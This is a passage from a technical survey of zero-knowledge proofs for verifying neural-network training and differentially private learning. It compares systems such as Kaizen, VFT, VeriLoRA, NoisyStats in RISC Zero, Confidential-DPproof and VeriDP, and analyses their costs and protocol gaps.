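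This adds equations at every step, because the operator has to prove the verifier's work as well. The hash-based proof estimated earlier made 50 queries with 90 path hashes each, or 4,500 hashes. One SHA-256 hash takes roughly 25,000 equations in a typical circuit, so the paths alone would need more than 110 million. Poseidon needs about 300 per hash, which reduces the total to 1.35 million, and this is why VFT uses Poseidon or a similar function. That is still far too many for the one-weight model, whose training step contains two multiplications of variables. An operator with a small model would do better to prove several hundred steps at once and connect those groups by recursion.

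In elliptic-curve proofs, the coordinates of the curve's points usually belong to a different finite field from the one used for the proof's arithmetic, so the prover has to imitate each operation on them with many smaller ones. Some designs avoid this by alternating between two curves, chosen so that the coordinates of each curve's points belong to the field used for arithmetic in the other curve's proofs. Akgül and colleagues list such a *cycle of curves* as one of their options.

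Recursion also weakens the theoretical case for security. The usual security proof models the hash function that supplies the verifier's challenges as a random oracle, which has no code, but the outer proof has to contain the code of the inner verifier's hash function. The standard argument that a successful prover must know the witness also works by extracting each inner proof from the proof that verifies it. The work of extraction can multiply at every level, so the argument is much weaker for a chain of 10,000 proofs than for a tree that joins them in pairs, which has only 14 levels. Nobody has turned either gap into an attack on an ordinary training program.

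### Folding two steps into one

*Folding* avoids most of the inner verifier's work by merging the equations of two steps before proving either. Suppose each step has one equation, $ab=c$. The first step has the values 2, 3 and 6, and the second has 4, 5 and 20. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and the prover adds 10 times each value of the second step to the matching value of the first:

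$$a=2+40=42,\qquad b=3+50=53,\qquad c=6+200=206.$$

These values don't satisfy $ab=c$, because multiplying the sums creates cross terms. They do satisfy a looser equation with two correction terms:

$$42\times53=11\times206-40.$$

The 11 is $1+10$. The −40 is 10 times a correction of −4, which the prover computes from the cross terms, $2\times5+4\times3-20-6=-4$, and must commit to before it sees the random number 10. If the prover had used 21 instead of 20 in the second step, it would have needed −15 instead of −4 to balance the equation, and it could only have known this after seeing the 10. For any correction it commits to beforehand, at most two random numbers let the false step pass.

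The result can be folded with the next step in the same way, so 10,000 steps become one set of equations about the size of a single step's, which the operator proves once at the end. Elliptic-curve commitments suit this because they can be added, so anyone can compute the commitment to the folded values from the two old commitments. At each step, the recursive program then has to check only a hash and a few operations on curve points. The operator must still commit to every value of every step, so folding reduces the work of joining steps much more than the work of proving them.

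*ZKTorch* (2025) applies a closely related method, *accumulation*, to the many small proofs its compiler produces for the parts of a neural network during inference. When Xia and colleagues ran it on a two-layer block, it took 400 seconds to produce a 15 KB proof, which could be checked in 0.07 seconds.

### Kaizen

Abbaszadeh and colleagues built Kaizen to prove full training of a neural network by gradient descent. For each iteration, Kaizen produces a sumcheck-based proof of the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, and recursively combines it with the proof of all earlier iterations. After every iteration, the operator has a commitment to the current model and a short proof of the whole run so far.

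A general-purpose recursive system would handle sumcheck proofs inefficiently, because each one ends with claims about the values of large committed polynomials, such as the weights, and checking those claims inside every later proof takes too much work. Kaizen uses *aggregatable* polynomial commitments, which let the prover merge the claims and postpone the check.

Take two committed lists, (3, 5) and (1, 5), whose multilinear extensions are $3+2x$ and $1+4x$. The prover claims their values at $x=5$ are 13 and 21. With a random multiplier of 10, the lists merge into (13, 55), whose extension is $13+42x$, and the claims merge into $13+10\times21=223$, or 29 modulo 97. The merged extension at 5 is also 223, so the claims hold. If the prover had claimed 22 instead of 21, the merged claim would have been 39 instead of 29. When two claims concern different points, a short sumcheck can first reduce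 them to the same point. At the end of the run, the prover has to open one merged polynomial instead of thousands, but the recursive proof must also show that each merger was correct.

The February 2024 preprint reports results for a version of VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. Proving took 22 minutes per iteration, 43 times faster than generic recursion, and used at most 1/224 of the memory. The proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to check. Later papers cite revised figures. Liang and colleagues give a proving time of 882 seconds (about 15 minutes), a proof size of 1.63 MB and a checking time of 130 milliseconds. Proof size and checking time do not depend on the number of iterations.

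These measurements each cover a single iteration. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that the network is a simplified VGG-11 whose architecture the Kaizen preprint does not describe. The original VGG-11 has about 133 million parameters. One pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 16 takes 3,125 iterations. At 882 seconds per iteration, proving that pass would take 32 days.

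The more recent *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) reduces proving time for a different kind of network, the recurrent network, which reads a text one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. Training passes errors back through all the earlier symbols, so each proof has to cover that whole chain. For a 12-million-parameter model, proving took 70 seconds per iteration, 8.5 times faster than the recursive system Li and Fan compared it with. The final proof is 165 KB and takes 20 milliseconds to check.

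### VFT and fine-tuning

Akgül and colleagues join the proofs of fine-tuning steps in a tree. A program takes two neighbouring proofs, checks that the first ends where the second begins, and produces one proof for both. The paper calls this folding, although the program it describes takes finished proofs as input. Ten thousand step proofs become 5,000, then 2,500, and after 14 rounds one remains. Joining them took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. Proving the steps themselves takes 47 hours at 16.8 seconds per step, so joining adds about 0.3% to the proving time. The certificate for those 10,000 steps is 2.6 MB. The certificate for a complete run is 4.1 MB and takes 181 milliseconds to check on a laptop.

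Joining steps also lets VFT enforce rules that can't be checked from any single step. For instance, the operator can prove that an epoch used no more than 600 medical examples, without revealing which ones. The proof carries a running count for each category and compares the totals with the limits.

VFT's step times are hard to interpret because the paper does not report the size of the model, as Xia and colleagues' comparison shows. Its standard setup has 64 texts per batch and up to 2,048 tokens per text. On one GPU, VeriLoRA's code took 253 seconds to prove a step on a single 2,048-token text with a 7-billion-parameter model. If VFT's steps cover the full batch with a similar model, VFT proves text nearly a thousand times as fast as VeriLoRA with at most four GPUs, so it seems more likely that VFT used a much smaller model.

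The protocol as written also has a gap that matters more in a long run. It accepts any new weight within a tolerance of the computed value, and that tolerance includes an error allowance of 0.003 for the approximate softmax. AdamW, the optimiser in these tests, often moves a weight by only about 0.0001 in a fine-tuning step. Read literally, the rule would let an operator leave every weight unchanged and still pass. An operator could also push a weight by 0.003 in the same direction 10,000 times, for a total of 30. Proofs failed when Akgül and colleagues tampered with the learning rate, but the program compares that setting with the agreed one separately, so those failures don't show that the weight check works. To close the gap, the tolerance has to apply only to the softmax values, with exact equations for everything computed from them.

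The paper also defines the digest of step $t$ ambiguously, both as a hash of the current weights and as a chained hash that also covers the previous digest and the learning rate. The customer can recompute the first from the delivered file, but not the second. A working version needs both hashes and a proof that they were computed from the same weights.

### Stacking steps instead of chaining them

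Sun and colleagues avoid recursion by stacking the matrices of many steps, which is possible because the operator knows all the values once the run is over. The update rule still links neighbouring steps, so the weights in layer $t+1$ of the stack must equal those in layer $t$ minus the learning rate times the gradient.

The saving is large because a commitment's size grows with the square root of the stack's size. For a network with 10 million weights, committing to the weights takes about 3,200 curve points, or 150 KB. Ten thousand separate commitments would need 1.5 GB, while one commitment to the full stack needs 15 MB.

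But the operator has to keep the whole history until it starts proving. At 4 bytes per number, the weights and gradients of this network take 80 MB per step, or 800 GB for 10,000 steps, and the digits for the ReLU checks take additional space. The proof also can't be extended if the customer later orders more training. A compromise is to stack 100 steps at a time and link the resulting 100 proofs by their commitments. The weight commitments would then total about 150 MB, and the operator could delete most of the history after each group.

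### Where the proving time goes

Xia and colleagues measured which parts of the work take the most time in six proving systems. For one VeriLoRA step with a 7-billion-parameter model, their figures work out as follows:

| Part of the work | 64 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening commitments to the fixed weights | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Opening commitments to intermediate values | 6.2 s | 54.6 s |
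| Generating the witness | 1.4 s | 40 s |
| Lookups, sumcheck and the rest | 19 s | 147 s |
| Total | 38 s | 253 s |

Opening a commitment here means proving a value of the committed polynomial. To generate the witness, the operator recomputes the step in field arithmetic and records every intermediate value. Witness generation grows fastest because transformers compare every pair of tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. Lookups took 27% to 39% of the time at all the lengths tested.

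Other systems have different bottlenecks. In zkLLM, which proves inference, witness generation took 44% of the time at 2,048 tokens. In ZKTorch, commitments took 56%, and in Expander, the sumchecks took over 80%. Hardware that accelerates one kind of operation therefore speeds up the whole proof by less than the advertised factor. Even if all the openings in the table took no time, the longer step would only fall from 253 seconds to 187. Xia and colleagues also made four changes to zkLLM's software that looked like improvements, but the total only went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds, because some changes saved a second or two and others added as much.

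Too little memory can make a proof impossible. A step with the 13-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens needed 56 GB, which fits on an 80 GB graphics card but not on a 40 GB one. The smaller model's step allocated about 2.9 TB in total and fitted on one card only because the software processes one layer at a time, freeing the memory after each one.

### Ten thousand steps

None of these papers reports a proof of a complete training run of a large model. Multiplying the published times per step by 10,000 gives a rough idea of what one would take:

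| System | Training step | Proving one step | Proving 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million parameters, 64 images | under 1 s | under 3 hours |
| VFT | model size not reported | 16.8 s | 1.9 days |
| SUMMER | 12 million parameters, recurrent | 70 s | 8 days |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion parameters, one text | 249 s | 29 days |
| Kaizen | 10 million parameters, 16 images | 15 min | 104 days |

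The VFT time is for a server with two to four GPUs. VeriLoRA's figure is for its slowest model on one GPU and excludes joining the steps, which Kaizen's figure includes. The rows describe different jobs, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but the gap between zkDL and Kaizen is striking because their networks have the same nominal size. zkDL runs on a GPU and doesn't have to prove a recursive verifier, and the two networks may also need very different amounts of arithmetic.

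A VeriLoRA step also trains on only one text, while the hospital's batches contain 100 records. If each record were 64 tokens long, a batch would have 6,400 tokens, about three times the longest text in Xia and colleagues' tests. Scaling up everything except the fixed-weight openings gives about 13 minutes per step for the 7-billion-parameter model, or 27 days for the hospital's 3,000 steps. This estimate is probably somewhat high, since tokens in different records don't have to be compared with each other.

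### Shortening the wait and paying for it

The operator can cut the waiting time by proving many steps at once. After training, it knows the weights before and after every step, so no proof has to wait for another. A hundred GPUs would reduce VeriLoRA's 29 days to about seven hours, and a thousand to 42 minutes. Joining the proofs in a tree adds little time. In a chain like Kaizen's, each joining operation has to wait for the one before. If each took one minute, joining 10,000 steps would take about a week, however many machines the operator had.

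To prove steps in parallel, the operator must save the model's state after each step or recompute it later. Saving every state is easy with low-rank fine-tuning. If a 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers with 65,536 trainable weights each, those weights and the optimiser's two running averages take about 25 MB per step, or 250 GB for 10,000 steps. With full training, the weights alone would take 280 TB. The operator could save every hundredth state and recompute the ones in between, if this gives exactly the same numbers.

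VeriLoRA commits to the fixed weights once and reuses that commitment at every step. Its longest weight commitment took 554 seconds, so repeating it at every step would add 64 days to a 10,000-step run. Several customers who fine-tune the same public model could share one commitment. Xia and colleagues suggest also merging the openings of those weights, as Kaizen's aggregation does for its own claims. At best, this would remove nearly all of the 11.5 seconds the openings take per step, which is 30% of the proving time for 64-token texts but under 5% for 2,048-token ones. Neither method helps full training, because all the weights change at every step.

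Proving in parallel doesn't reduce the total cost. VeriLoRA's 29 days of proving on one GPU would still take 692 GPU-hours if split among a thousand GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,400. If proving takes about a thousand times as long as training, as Liao and colleagues estimate, the training itself costs about $1.40, though measurements of that ratio differ widely.

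An operator competing on price will not absorb a cost like that, so the customer would have to pay. The hospital has little reason to, since it could hire a second operator to repeat the run for another $1.40, as long as both runs follow the same arithmetic. The lender has more reason to pay, because it can't give its records to an outsider for a repeat run, and $1,400 is a small compliance expense for a model that decides on thousands of loans. The operator could also commit to every step during training and delay the proofs until someone asks for them, perhaps for only a sample of the steps. The contract could then charge the customer for each valid proof and the operator for each one it fails to produce.

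## A worked case: private linear regression in a provable virtual machine

An operator can prove a whole training run on a laptop if the model is small enough. Ray and El Jazmi did this for a linear regression, which fits a straight line to pairs of numbers. Their proof also covers the random noise that protects the privacy of the people in the data. They published a first version in 2024 and a revised one, with a much faster prover, in June 2025.

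### What differential privacy promises

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's record can influence a result. It compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in a single record. A randomised program $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

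A small $\varepsilon$ means that someone who sees the output learns little about whether a given patient's record was in the data. The term $\delta$ allows a small probability that the guarantee fails. Ray and El Jazmi use $\varepsilon=2$ and $\delta=0$, so replacing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4.

The *Laplace mechanism* achieves this for a published number. Let $\Delta$, the *sensitivity*, be the most that one record can change the number. The program adds noise $z$ with the probability density

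$$\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z|/b},\qquad b=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the hospital publishes how many patients needed readmission. Replacing one record changes the count by at most 1, so $\Delta=1$ and the noise has a scale of $b=0.5$. If replacing one patient's record with another's raises the true count from 40 to 41, the two noise curves have the same shape but their centers are 1 apart. At any published value, their heights differ by a factor of at most $e^{1/b}=e^2$, as the definition requires. The noise is smaller than one patient 86% of the time, so the count remains useful.

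### The NoisyStats algorithm

A regression line needs two numbers, a slope and an intercept. Ray and El Jazmi compute them with NoisyStats, an existing algorithm that expects both variables to lie between 0 and 1. It starts from the averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ and two sums over the $n$ records:

$$\text{ncov}=\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y),\qquad \text{nvar}=\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

Ordinary regression divides the first by the second to get the slope. NoisyStats adds noise in three places:

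1. It draws $L_1$ and $L_2$ from Laplace distributions with scale $3(1-1/n)/\varepsilon$, because one record can change either sum by at most $1-1/n$.
2. If $\text{nvar}+L_2$ is zero or negative, it stops and reports failure. Otherwise the slope is $\tilde\alpha=(\text{ncov}+L_1)/(\text{nvar}+L_2)$.
3. It draws $L_3$ with scale $3(1+|\tilde\alpha|)/(n\varepsilon)$ and returns the intercept $\bar y-\tilde\alpha\bar x+L_3$.

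The factor 3 appears because the algorithm publishes three noisy quantities and their privacy losses add up, so each may use only a third of $\varepsilon$.

With 1,400 records, ages spread evenly over the interval, and $\varepsilon=2$, nvar is about $1{,}400/12\approx117$. The noise added to it has a scale of 1.5, so the slope changes only slightly. With ten records, nvar would be below 1, smaller than the noise scale, and the slope would be meaningless.

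### Putting the records inside the program

Ray and El Jazmi wrote the algorithm in Rust and ran it in RISC Zero's zkVM. According to RISC Zero, the verifier needs the program's *image ID*, a hash of the compiled program file. The proof shows that the program with this image ID ran correctly and produced the claimed output.

The first version sent the records to the program through the virtual machine's input channel. Converting the incoming bytes into numbers and checking their types took about 232 million cycles, all of which the proof had to cover. That is enough to fill about 14 of RISC Zero's longest traces before the regression begins. The revised version builds the records into the program file, so the program needs only their starting address in memory. Loading now takes about 640 cycles, although the program still has to read each number when it computes the sums.

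With this shortcut, the image ID depends on the records, so the hospital has to build the program files itself, or at least hash them, before it can check anything. Its work therefore grows in proportion to the data, but the dataset here is small. At four bytes per number, 50,000 pairs take up 400 KB, which an ordinary processor hashes in about a millisecond.

Verification is more awkward for a regulator. The proof reveals nothing about the patients, but to confirm that the image ID belongs to the agreed training program, the regulator must either recompute it from the file, which contains the patient records, or trust the hospital. A better design would keep the records out of the file, hash them inside the proof and publish the hash in the output. The same program and image ID would then work for every dataset, and the regulator could compile the program from public source code. Hashing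 a batch of 1,400 records would add about 175 rounds of SHA-256 to the proof.

### Six minutes on a laptop

The experiment used 50,000 synthetic hospital records from a public dataset. Ray and El Jazmi kept two columns, the patient's age and the amount billed, and fitted a line that predicts the bill from the age. The laptop had an Intel i9 processor, 32 GB of memory and an Nvidia RTX 4070 graphics card with 8 GB of video memory.

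The card's memory limited how many records one proof could cover, so they split the data into batches and proved a separate regression on each. Fixed-point numbers allowed batches of 1,400 records, compared with 175 for floating-point numbers, which the simulated processor has to imitate with many integer instructions. The 2024 version also used batches of 175:

| Version and setup | Records | Proofs | Proving time | Records per second |
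|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, graphics card, floating-point | 60,000 | 343 | 55 min | 18 |
| 2025, processor only, fixed-point | 50,000 | not reported | 1,560 s | 32 |
| 2025, graphics card, floating-point | 50,000 | 286 | 858 s | 58 |
| 2025, graphics card, fixed-point | 50,000 | 36 | 360 s | 139 |

The number of proofs in the 2025 rows follows from the batch sizes. Proving was about four times as fast with the graphics card as with the processor alone, well short of the "orders of magnitude" in the paper's conclusion. Switching from floating-point to fixed-point numbers made proving another 2.4 times as fast. A floating-point batch of 175 records took 9 seconds in 2024 and 3 seconds in 2025, and the more efficient loading may account for much of the difference.

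Ray and El Jazmi suggest that 36 such graphics cards working in parallel could prove the whole dataset in under ten seconds. They cite the machines once used to mine Ethereum to show how much hardware exists. Those machines would be a poor choice for real records, because every machine that proves a batch has access to the patient data in it.

The 2024 dataset had its own privacy problem. Ray and El Jazmi were interested in running times, so they padded its 10,000 distinct records to 60,000 with random copies. A patient who appears six times can have up to six times the influence on the result, so the guarantee for that patient weakens from $\varepsilon=2$ to as much as 12, which allows a factor of over 160,000 instead of 7.4.

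The regression on 50,000 pairs takes a few hundred thousand additions and multiplications, which a laptop finishes in well under a millisecond. The hospital could fit the line and add the noise itself in less time than it takes to check a single proof, so in this case a proof is useful only to someone who isn't allowed to see the records. The experiment is better read as a test of whether a general-purpose zkVM can handle private training at all.

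### How long verification takes

Ray and El Jazmi report that verifying the entire computation took about 0.17 seconds, whatever hardware or number format the prover used. That figure is hard to reconcile with their plot for a single batch, where verification takes between 9.5 and 11.5 milliseconds for batches of 140 to 1,400 records. At that rate, verifying 36 proofs one after another would take about 0.4 seconds, and verifying the 286 floating-point proofs would take nearly 3 seconds.

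Checking several proofs at once could cut the time for 36 proofs to 0.17 seconds, but the same laptop would then need over a second for 286, so a single figure can't be right for both. Perhaps 0.17 seconds is the time to verify one larger proof from the processor-only run. It is close to the 2024 rate of 0.14 seconds per proof (47 seconds for 343 proofs).

The difference matters little for 50,000 records, but it affects the main theoretical claim, that the verifier's work grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. This appears to hold within a batch, but beyond 1,400 records, more data requires more proofs, and the verifier's total work grows in proportion to the dataset. Ten million records would need more than 7,000 proofs and over a minute of checking. (The paper's statement that 23 queries suffice for 10 million steps has the separate problem described earlier.) Recursion would restore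 the logarithmic growth by joining the batch proofs into one, but the prover would have to do more work.

### Thirty-six lines instead of one

After checking the proofs, the customer averages the 36 slopes and the 36 intercepts. The resulting line generally differs from the one that a regression on all the data would give. For example, a batch containing the points (0, 0) and (2, 2) has a slope of 1, and a batch containing (0, 0) and (4, 0) has a slope of 0. The average slope is 0.5, but a regression on all four points gives a slope of 1/11, or about 0.09. The point (4, 0) lies farthest out and should count the most, but averaging the slopes ignores how widely the ages in each batch are spread.

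If the records are in random order and the batches are large, the two lines will be close. But if the hospital's file is sorted by age, each batch covers only a narrow range of ages, so the average can be very inaccurate.

Splitting the data also increases the error caused by the noise. NoisyStats adds noise of about the same scale to the sums whether they cover 1,400 records or 50,000, but the sums for a batch are 36 times smaller, so the error in each batch's slope is about 36 times larger. Averaging the 36 slopes reduces this error by a factor of $\sqrt{36}=6$, because the errors are independent. The final slope therefore has about six times as much noise as a single regression on all the records, or about 17 times as much with 286 batches. The extra noise gives patients no stronger privacy guarantee, since each patient is in only one batch and the guarantee remains $\varepsilon=2$.

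Even if all 36 proofs are valid, the customer can receive a different model from the one it ordered. The contract would have to specify the averaged line as the product, the order of the records, and what to do if a batch reports failure.

### The same noise ten times

The paper lists the slope and intercept at ten points during training, with a second column for the noisy intercept. In every row, the noisy intercept is exactly 0.91 higher than the plain one:

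| Row | Slope | Intercept | Noisy intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2647.30 | −5397.57 | −5396.66 |
| 2 | 491.68 | 23344.14 | 23345.05 |
| 3 | −1111.96 | 45260.56 | 45261.47 |
| 10 | −530.29 | 36588.17 | 36589.08 |

Fresh draws from a Laplace distribution would not agree to two decimal places ten times in a row. NoisyStats would also change the scale of the noise from row to row, because the scale depends on the slope and the number of records. There is only one slope column, although the algorithm also adds noise to the slope, and any change in the slope should carry over to the intercept.

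The noise also looks far too small. The slopes of $2,647 per year of age in the first row and −$1,112 in the third suggest that these rows were computed from only a handful of records. With ten records, $L_3$ alone should have a scale of at least 0.15 on the interval from 0 to 1, which is $7,500 if the bills span $50,000. NoisyStats requires data scaled to that interval, but the table is in dollars and years, and neither version of the paper describes a conversion.

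The private model's average prediction error differs from the ordinary model's by only half a cent, which Ray and El Jazmi take as evidence that the private model learns well despite the noise. Shifting the intercept by $0.91 would also produce nearly identical errors, so the comparison doesn't show that a properly private model would be as accurate.

Noise that never changes gives no protection. Anyone who learns its value can subtract it. Even someone who doesn't know the value can cancel the noise by obtaining two models, one trained with a patient's data and one without, and subtracting one intercept from the other. The difference is that patient's exact effect on the intercept.

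The noise may have been drawn once and reused only for this table. But neither version explains who supplies the random numbers. A program in a zkVM always gives the same output for the same input, so its randomness has to come from outside. If it comes from the operator's computer while the program runs, the operator can send numbers that make the noise almost zero and still obtain a valid proof. If the hospital builds a seed into the program file, the operator can't choose the noise, but anyone who obtains the file can remove it. A seed that both sides contribute to, as described earlier, solves the first problem, and keeping it out of the file solves the second.

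### From a regression to back-propagation

Linear regression doesn't require gradient descent, but a second paper by Ray and El Jazmi, *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation* (2025), extends the method to backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in neural networks. They wrote the whole network in Rust, without machine-learning libraries, and again ran it with fixed-point numbers inside a virtual machine. According to the abstract, the prover's time grows linearly and the verifier's logarithmically, and the proof reveals nothing about the training data.

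The abstract gives no network sizes or running times, so it doesn't show how far the approach scales. The regression gives some indication, since one batch of 1,400 pairs of numbers filled the memory of an 8 GB graphics card, and one training step for even a small image classifier takes millions of multiplications. If the network also trains in separately proved batches, the operator has to link the proofs, because averaging independent results, as in the regression, would not produce the agreed run.

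### Confidential-DPproof

The first proofs that noise was added correctly were for tasks simpler than training. VerDP, which *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes as a forerunner, proves the answers to private database queries. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) formally defined verifiable differential privacy, including for data split among several provers. *VDDP* (2025) reports proving that noise was added correctly between 50 and about 4 million times as fast as an earlier method, VDBM.

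For neural networks the usual private training method is *DP-SGD*, differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Its step, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) sets it out, first computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record and shortens it if it is longer than a limit $C$:

$$\bar g_i=g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right).$$

With $C=1$, for example, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Each record now contributes a gradient of length at most $C$. The program adds up the shortened gradients, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every component of the sum, and divides by the number of records in the batch. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee. A verifier that knows the operator followed the algorithm can use a public formula to compute $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ from $\sigma$, the batch size and the number of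 steps.

Without a proof, an outsider can test a privacy claim only by attacking the finished model and measuring how much it leaks. This can show that the claim is false but can't confirm it, because a better attack may exist. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which attacks showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 1.6, while the theory guaranteed only that it was at most 8. The paper's system proves every step of DP-SGD to an auditor who sees neither the data nor the model.

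Shamsabadi and colleagues use a joint seed, like the one described earlier, to keep the company from choosing weak noise and the auditor from learning the noise. The company commits to a random key $k$, and the auditor replies with a random value $r$ and a signature covering both $r$ and the commitment. The seed is $s=k\oplus r$, the bitwise exclusive-or of the two. The company keeps the seed secret and proves that all the random numbers in the run come from it.

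The proof must also turn these random bits into normally distributed noise. It uses the Box–Muller formula, which takes two uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and returns two independent normal ones:

$$z_1=\sqrt{-2\ln u_1}\,\cos(2\pi u_2),\qquad z_2=\sqrt{-2\ln u_1}\,\sin(2\pi u_2).$$

For example, it produces 0.59 and 1.02 from $u_1=1/2$ and $u_2=1/6$. The logarithm, square root, cosine and sine all need many equations, but the program draws noise only once per batch and computes a gradient for every record. With 4,096 input features, Shamsabadi and colleagues measured 1.46 seconds to prove that one record's gradient was computed and shortened correctly, and 4.56 seconds to prove the noise for a whole batch. In a batch of 100 records, the noise would take about 3% of the proving time.

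Such proofs take less computation if they cover fewer gradients. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* achieves this for losses with a single minimum. Replacing one record moves that minimum by at most a known distance, so noise scaled to that distance is enough to hide the record. The prover can then use any method to reach the minimum. Instead of proving each step, it proves at the end of each training phase that the gradient is close to zero, which means the weights are close to the minimum. Deep networks have many minima, so the method doesn't directly apply to them.

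Shamsabadi and colleagues kept the gradients manageable by training only the last layer. For CIFAR-10, a network trained on public pictures first turned each image into a list of features, and DP-SGD then fitted a logistic regression to those features. The results show the price of accuracy in both time and privacy:

| Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Certified $\varepsilon$ | Running time |
|---|---|---|
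| 80% | 0.18 | 4 hours |
| 88% | 0.28 | 25 hours |
| 91% | 0.55 | 100 hours |

Confidential-DPproof's full run took 100 hours for 225 steps, or about 27 minutes per step. Ray and El Jazmi contrast this with their own six minutes but concede that the two tasks are too different for a meaningful comparison. Confidential-DPproof's $\varepsilon$ of 0.55 allows a factor of only 1.7, compared with 7.4 for the regression. They also point out that Confidential-DPproof doesn't prove the step from images to features.

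That gap affects privacy as well as correctness. If the company mixed information from several people into one row before committing to the features, limiting each row's influence would no longer limit each person's. Shamsabadi and colleagues say a later version could check for this. They also draw batches from a shuffled list, while the formula for $\varepsilon$ assumes that the program picks each record independently. They say changing this would add almost no overhead.

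### VeriDP

Confidential-DPproof needs the auditor online for the whole proof. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves each DP-SGD step with sumcheck and GKR, then recursively combines the steps into one 3–4 KB proof of the whole run that anyone can check in 2 to 5 milliseconds. The proof for each step shows that its records belong to the committed dataset and that the gradients, clipping, noise and weight update were computed correctly.

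A single proof for a complete run, as in Confidential-DPproof, covers every step and fails if any of them is wrong. Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore seem mistaken when they argue that it would let a participant weaken the noise in early rounds and make up for it later. VeriDP adds the ability to check a run while it is still going on, which is useful when several hospitals train a shared model together and one of them may not be adding its noise.

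Removing the auditor weakens the protection against chosen noise. VeriDP's operator picks $k$ and derives the seed alone, as

$$s=k\oplus H\big(\mathrm{Com}(k)\,\|\,\text{context}\big),$$

where the context names the run, the step, the batch and the dataset. Because the operator can compute the hash itself, it can search for a convenient $k$ before publishing the commitment, as in the earlier shuffling example. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that their design prevents this search, yet they also recommend adding public randomness that nobody can predict, such as a value from a randomness beacon.

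The operator gains more from choosing the seed when the model is small. NoisyStats draws only three noise values, and among a million seeds the operator can expect to find one that makes all three about a hundred times smaller than intended. A network with 10,000 weights draws 10,000 values per step, and their overall size varies so little that the best of a million seeds would reduce it by about 3% in any one step. For large networks, the greater danger is that the operator trains several complete models with different seeds and delivers the most accurate.

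VeriDP's formula also differs from standard DP-SGD by adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to the average gradient instead of the sum. For a batch of 100, this makes the noise 100 times as large as in the standard version, which would protect the patients more than necessary and probably ruin the model. The formula may be a mistake, but a customer should find out which version the program uses.

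The survey by Xia and colleagues lists VeriDP with networks of up to 11.2 million parameters and proving times of 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record on one processor core, with memory as the main limit. The hospital's order involves 300,000 record gradients (100 in each of 3,000 steps), so proving it at those rates would take between 28 hours and 30 days on one core. Xia and colleagues also ran the public code on much smaller models. For a model with 17 parameters, proving a step took 92 times as long as computing it, and for one with 513 parameters, 143 times as long. For a network with about 102,000 parameters, a step took 10.6 seconds.

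Whether the noise in such a proof follows a normal distribution depends on how the program stores numbers. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest a fixed-point format with 16 binary digits after the point. The smallest positive $u_1$ is then $2^{-16}$, so the Box–Muller formula cannot return a value above 4.71. True normal noise exceeds that size about once in 400,000 draws, or about 28 times per step in a network with 11.2 million weights. The privacy theorem assumes that these rare large values can occur. If they can't, some results are possible only if one patient's record is included, and $\delta$ has to be large enough to cover such cases. Storing $u_1$ with more digits makes them rarer, but checking the proof alone won't reveal the problem, because the proof only shows that the operator drew the noise as the program prescribes.

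## Floating-point training and exact proofs

Graphics processors normally train networks in *floating-point* arithmetic, which stores each number as a few significant digits and an exponent. Most of the proofs described so far cover fixed-point numbers and exact arithmetic in a finite field. If an operator trains in floating point and then proves a fixed-point copy of the run, the proof covers a different computation, which can produce different weights.

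Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this gap acceptable for inference but not for training, because they want to show a regulator which operations a cluster of GPUs performed. The hospital's problem is easier because it can order a fixed-point run, and the proof then covers exactly the run it ordered.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits. It can store 256 and 258 but not 257, which it rounds to 256. The result of a sum therefore depends on where the brackets go:

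$$(256+1)+1=256,\qquad 256+(1+1)=258.$$

The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 digits, so the same thing happens at 16,777,216.

A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads and then combines their partial sums. The numbers 256, 1, 1 and −256 have a true sum of 2, but adding them from left to right in bfloat16 gives 0. Adding the first two, then the last two, and then the two results gives $256-255=1$. Adding 256 and −256 first, and then the 1s, gives 2. GPUs usually keep running totals in 32 bits, which makes such discrepancies much smaller but doesn't remove them.

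*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes two reasons the order of addition can vary. Some programs let each thread add its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order can change from run to run. Others always use the same order on a given setup, but a different batch size, software version or chip can change it.

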